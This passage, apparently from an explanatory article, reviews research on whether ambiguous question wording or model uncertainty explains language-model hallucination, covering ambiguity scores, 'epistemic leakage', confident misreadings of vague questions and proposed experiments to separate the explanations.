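| The two names, but not who was in which film | 50% each | 50% each | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the 2016 film | Johansson 100% | Johansson 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three models have the same total uncertainty, but naming the film would settle the first model's answer and leave the third model as uncertain as before. The method measures no uncertainty in the last case, although the question is just as ambiguous and the answer for 1967 is wrong.

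Hou and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on 200 AmbigQA questions. Their ambiguity score distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy. The AUROC rose to 0.898 when they used the dataset's human-written clarifications, so the main difficulty seems to be finding a question's possible meanings.

They also used ordinary rephrasings in place of clarifications to detect wrong answers. On 200 Google search questions, total uncertainty across the rephrasings had an AUROC of 0.723, against 0.638 when the same question was repeated. On school mathematics problems, the figures were 0.897 and 0.882. With so few questions, the second difference is too small to be good evidence that rephrasing works better.

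The division has a problem that Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, call "epistemic leakage". Suppose both clarifications specify the 1967 film in slightly different words, and the model answers Holloway 90% of the time for one and 10% for the other. The formula gives 0.53 bits of ambiguity, although both questions are clear and mean the same thing, because it is measuring the model's sensitivity to wording. The formula can also miss real ambiguity when the model knows only one film, as in the last row of the table.

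Nahum and colleagues tested for leakage by keeping the clarifications the same and changing the model that answered them. With smaller models, the ambiguity score's AUROC on AmbigQA fell by up to 4.2 percentage points, even though the questions were just as ambiguous. The two parts were also correlated, at up to about 0.5 for a related method. Some of that correlation might be genuine, because questions about obscure subjects may be both vague and hard. But the correlation usually fell when they calculated ambiguity from the clarifications without the answers, which supports leakage as the explanation.

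Their alternative groups the clarifications by meaning and scores a question as more ambiguous if it has more plausible meanings. Across three benchmarks, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and a Llama 3.2 model, its average AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the best method that used answers. The alternative needed far less computation, but neither method is accurate enough for a user to rely on when deciding whether a question needs rewording.

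Tang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of what to measure. They argue that a model should act on the meanings it can answer, even if the question has others. In their method, a model lists possible answers, writes a clarification that should lead to each one, and then answers the clarifications. It keeps only the answers it reliably reaches again. The model should abstain if no answers survive, give the answer if one does, and ask the user which meaning they intended if several do.

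The method chose among these actions better than alternative methods did in most tests, which included GPT-5.5. However, a false belief can also survive the cycle, because a model may reach the same wrong answer every time.

### Whether uncertainty is how poor comprehension acts

An unclear question might cause errors by making the model unsure. For example, a model that can't tell which Giants a question is about may divide its probability between a football answer and a baseball answer. Uncertainty would then be a step between the unclear wording and the error, rather than a rival to comprehension as an explanation, as it has been so far. A clearer question would help by removing that uncertainty.

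In the example of 1,000 questions, suppose poor wording alone causes the 200 near ties, and clearer wording raises the chance of a right answer on each from 0.5 to 0.95. Nothing changes for the other 800.

| | Wording has no effect | Clearer wording settles the near ties |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 88 | 133 |
| Right, then wrong | 88 | 43 |
| Right after rephrasing | 680 | 770 |
| "Success rate" among the failures | 27.5% | 41.6% |

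In both cases, the model makes more errors on uncertain questions, and rephrasing has more effect on them. A success rate of 41.6% wouldn't identify the cause either, because a slightly different mix of questions could produce the same rate even if wording had no effect. The 133 gains against 43 losses do show that the new wording is better, but not whether the improvement came from greater clarity or added information.

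Adjusting statistically for the model's uncertainty can't show whether unclear wording causes hallucination. Comparing equally uncertain questions may remove the correlation between wording and hallucination because patchy knowledge causes both uncertainty and errors, which would make the correlation misleading. But the correlation may also disappear if unclear wording causes errors by making the model uncertain, and then the comparison has removed a real effect.

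There is also evidence that poor comprehension often doesn't show up as uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared three versions of 539 questions. One version had a single right answer, another had several, and the last was too vague to answer without clarification. The study tested GPT-4.1 and four open models, using 16 measures of uncertainty.

The models nearly always picked one meaning of the vague question, and their uncertainty scores were lower on vague questions than on clear questions they got wrong. Semantic entropy's score for detecting bad answers fell from 0.59 on clear questions to 0.44 when the vague ones were included, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. In a smaller check with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6, uncertainty measures also worked less well when the other kinds of question were included.

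This is evidence against the idea that unclear questions harm answers mainly by making models visibly unsure. It doesn't rule out a smaller effect of that kind, because vague questions might still cause more uncertainty than clear ones that a model answers correctly. The evidence also means that near ties can't explain every error. If a model confidently answers the wrong question, a test of repeated answers won't detect the error, but clearer wording might correct it.

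Models can also make confident errors when the question is clear and they know the facts. Hu and colleagues had models choose which of two similar scientists matched a description containing one fact that ruled out the other. Across 2,925 questions and eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models still made many errors when they could correctly answer separate questions about the relevant facts. Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations. For example, a model may choose Einstein because the description mentions special relativity, even when it says that the scientist did *not* formulate it. If so, these errors come neither from ignorance nor from the model finding the two answers almost equally likely. It is reasonable to call them failures of comprehension, but a person would find the descriptions easy to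 understand.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

In the most direct test, people would rate different wordings of each question for clarity before anyone saw the answers. Researchers would then randomly sample many answers from a model for each wording and estimate the chance of a right answer. If near ties explain the effect of rephrasing, the clearer wordings will do better on some questions and worse on others, with no average advantage. If clarity matters, they will do better on average.

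The spread of answers to each wording would show how clarity works. If it works by reducing the model's uncertainty, answers to the clearer wording should vary less and concentrate on the right answer. Less variation alone wouldn't show this, because a wording such as "Which British company owned the Dartmouth?" might make a model more consistent but more often wrong. If a model gives the same wrong answer each time to the unclear wording but the right answer to the clearer one, it was probably misreading the question rather than uncertain of the answer.

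Hou and colleagues came close to running part of this test. They had GPT-3.5 clarify ambiguous questions, then measured the ambiguity again, and the score fell substantially. But a lower score doesn't show that the remaining answers were true. They also found that with more clarifications, at least one answer was more likely to match the user's intended meaning. That figure can only rise as answers are added, so it has the same weakness as trying five rephrasings and counting a success if any of them works.

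Researchers could also use a test like that of Calderon and colleagues to find out which facts the model has stored. If clearer wording seems to help as much with facts the model has not stored as with those it has, the likely causes are hints in the new wording or lucky guesses.

The results differ depending on how the prompt was changed. In Faghih and colleagues' tests, ordinary paraphrases produced gains and losses that nearly cancelled out on SimpleQA, as expected from near ties. When Sadi and colleagues removed a key detail, losses outnumbered gains by almost five to one, which is far too lopsided for near ties alone to explain. But removing a detail takes away information as well as clarity, so this result doesn't show that clearer wording would help when the information stays the same.

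A user comparing two prompts can't tell these explanations apart with only a handful of answers. If a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly with either wording and answers each one ten times, one wording will get at least three more right answers than the other about 26% of the time.
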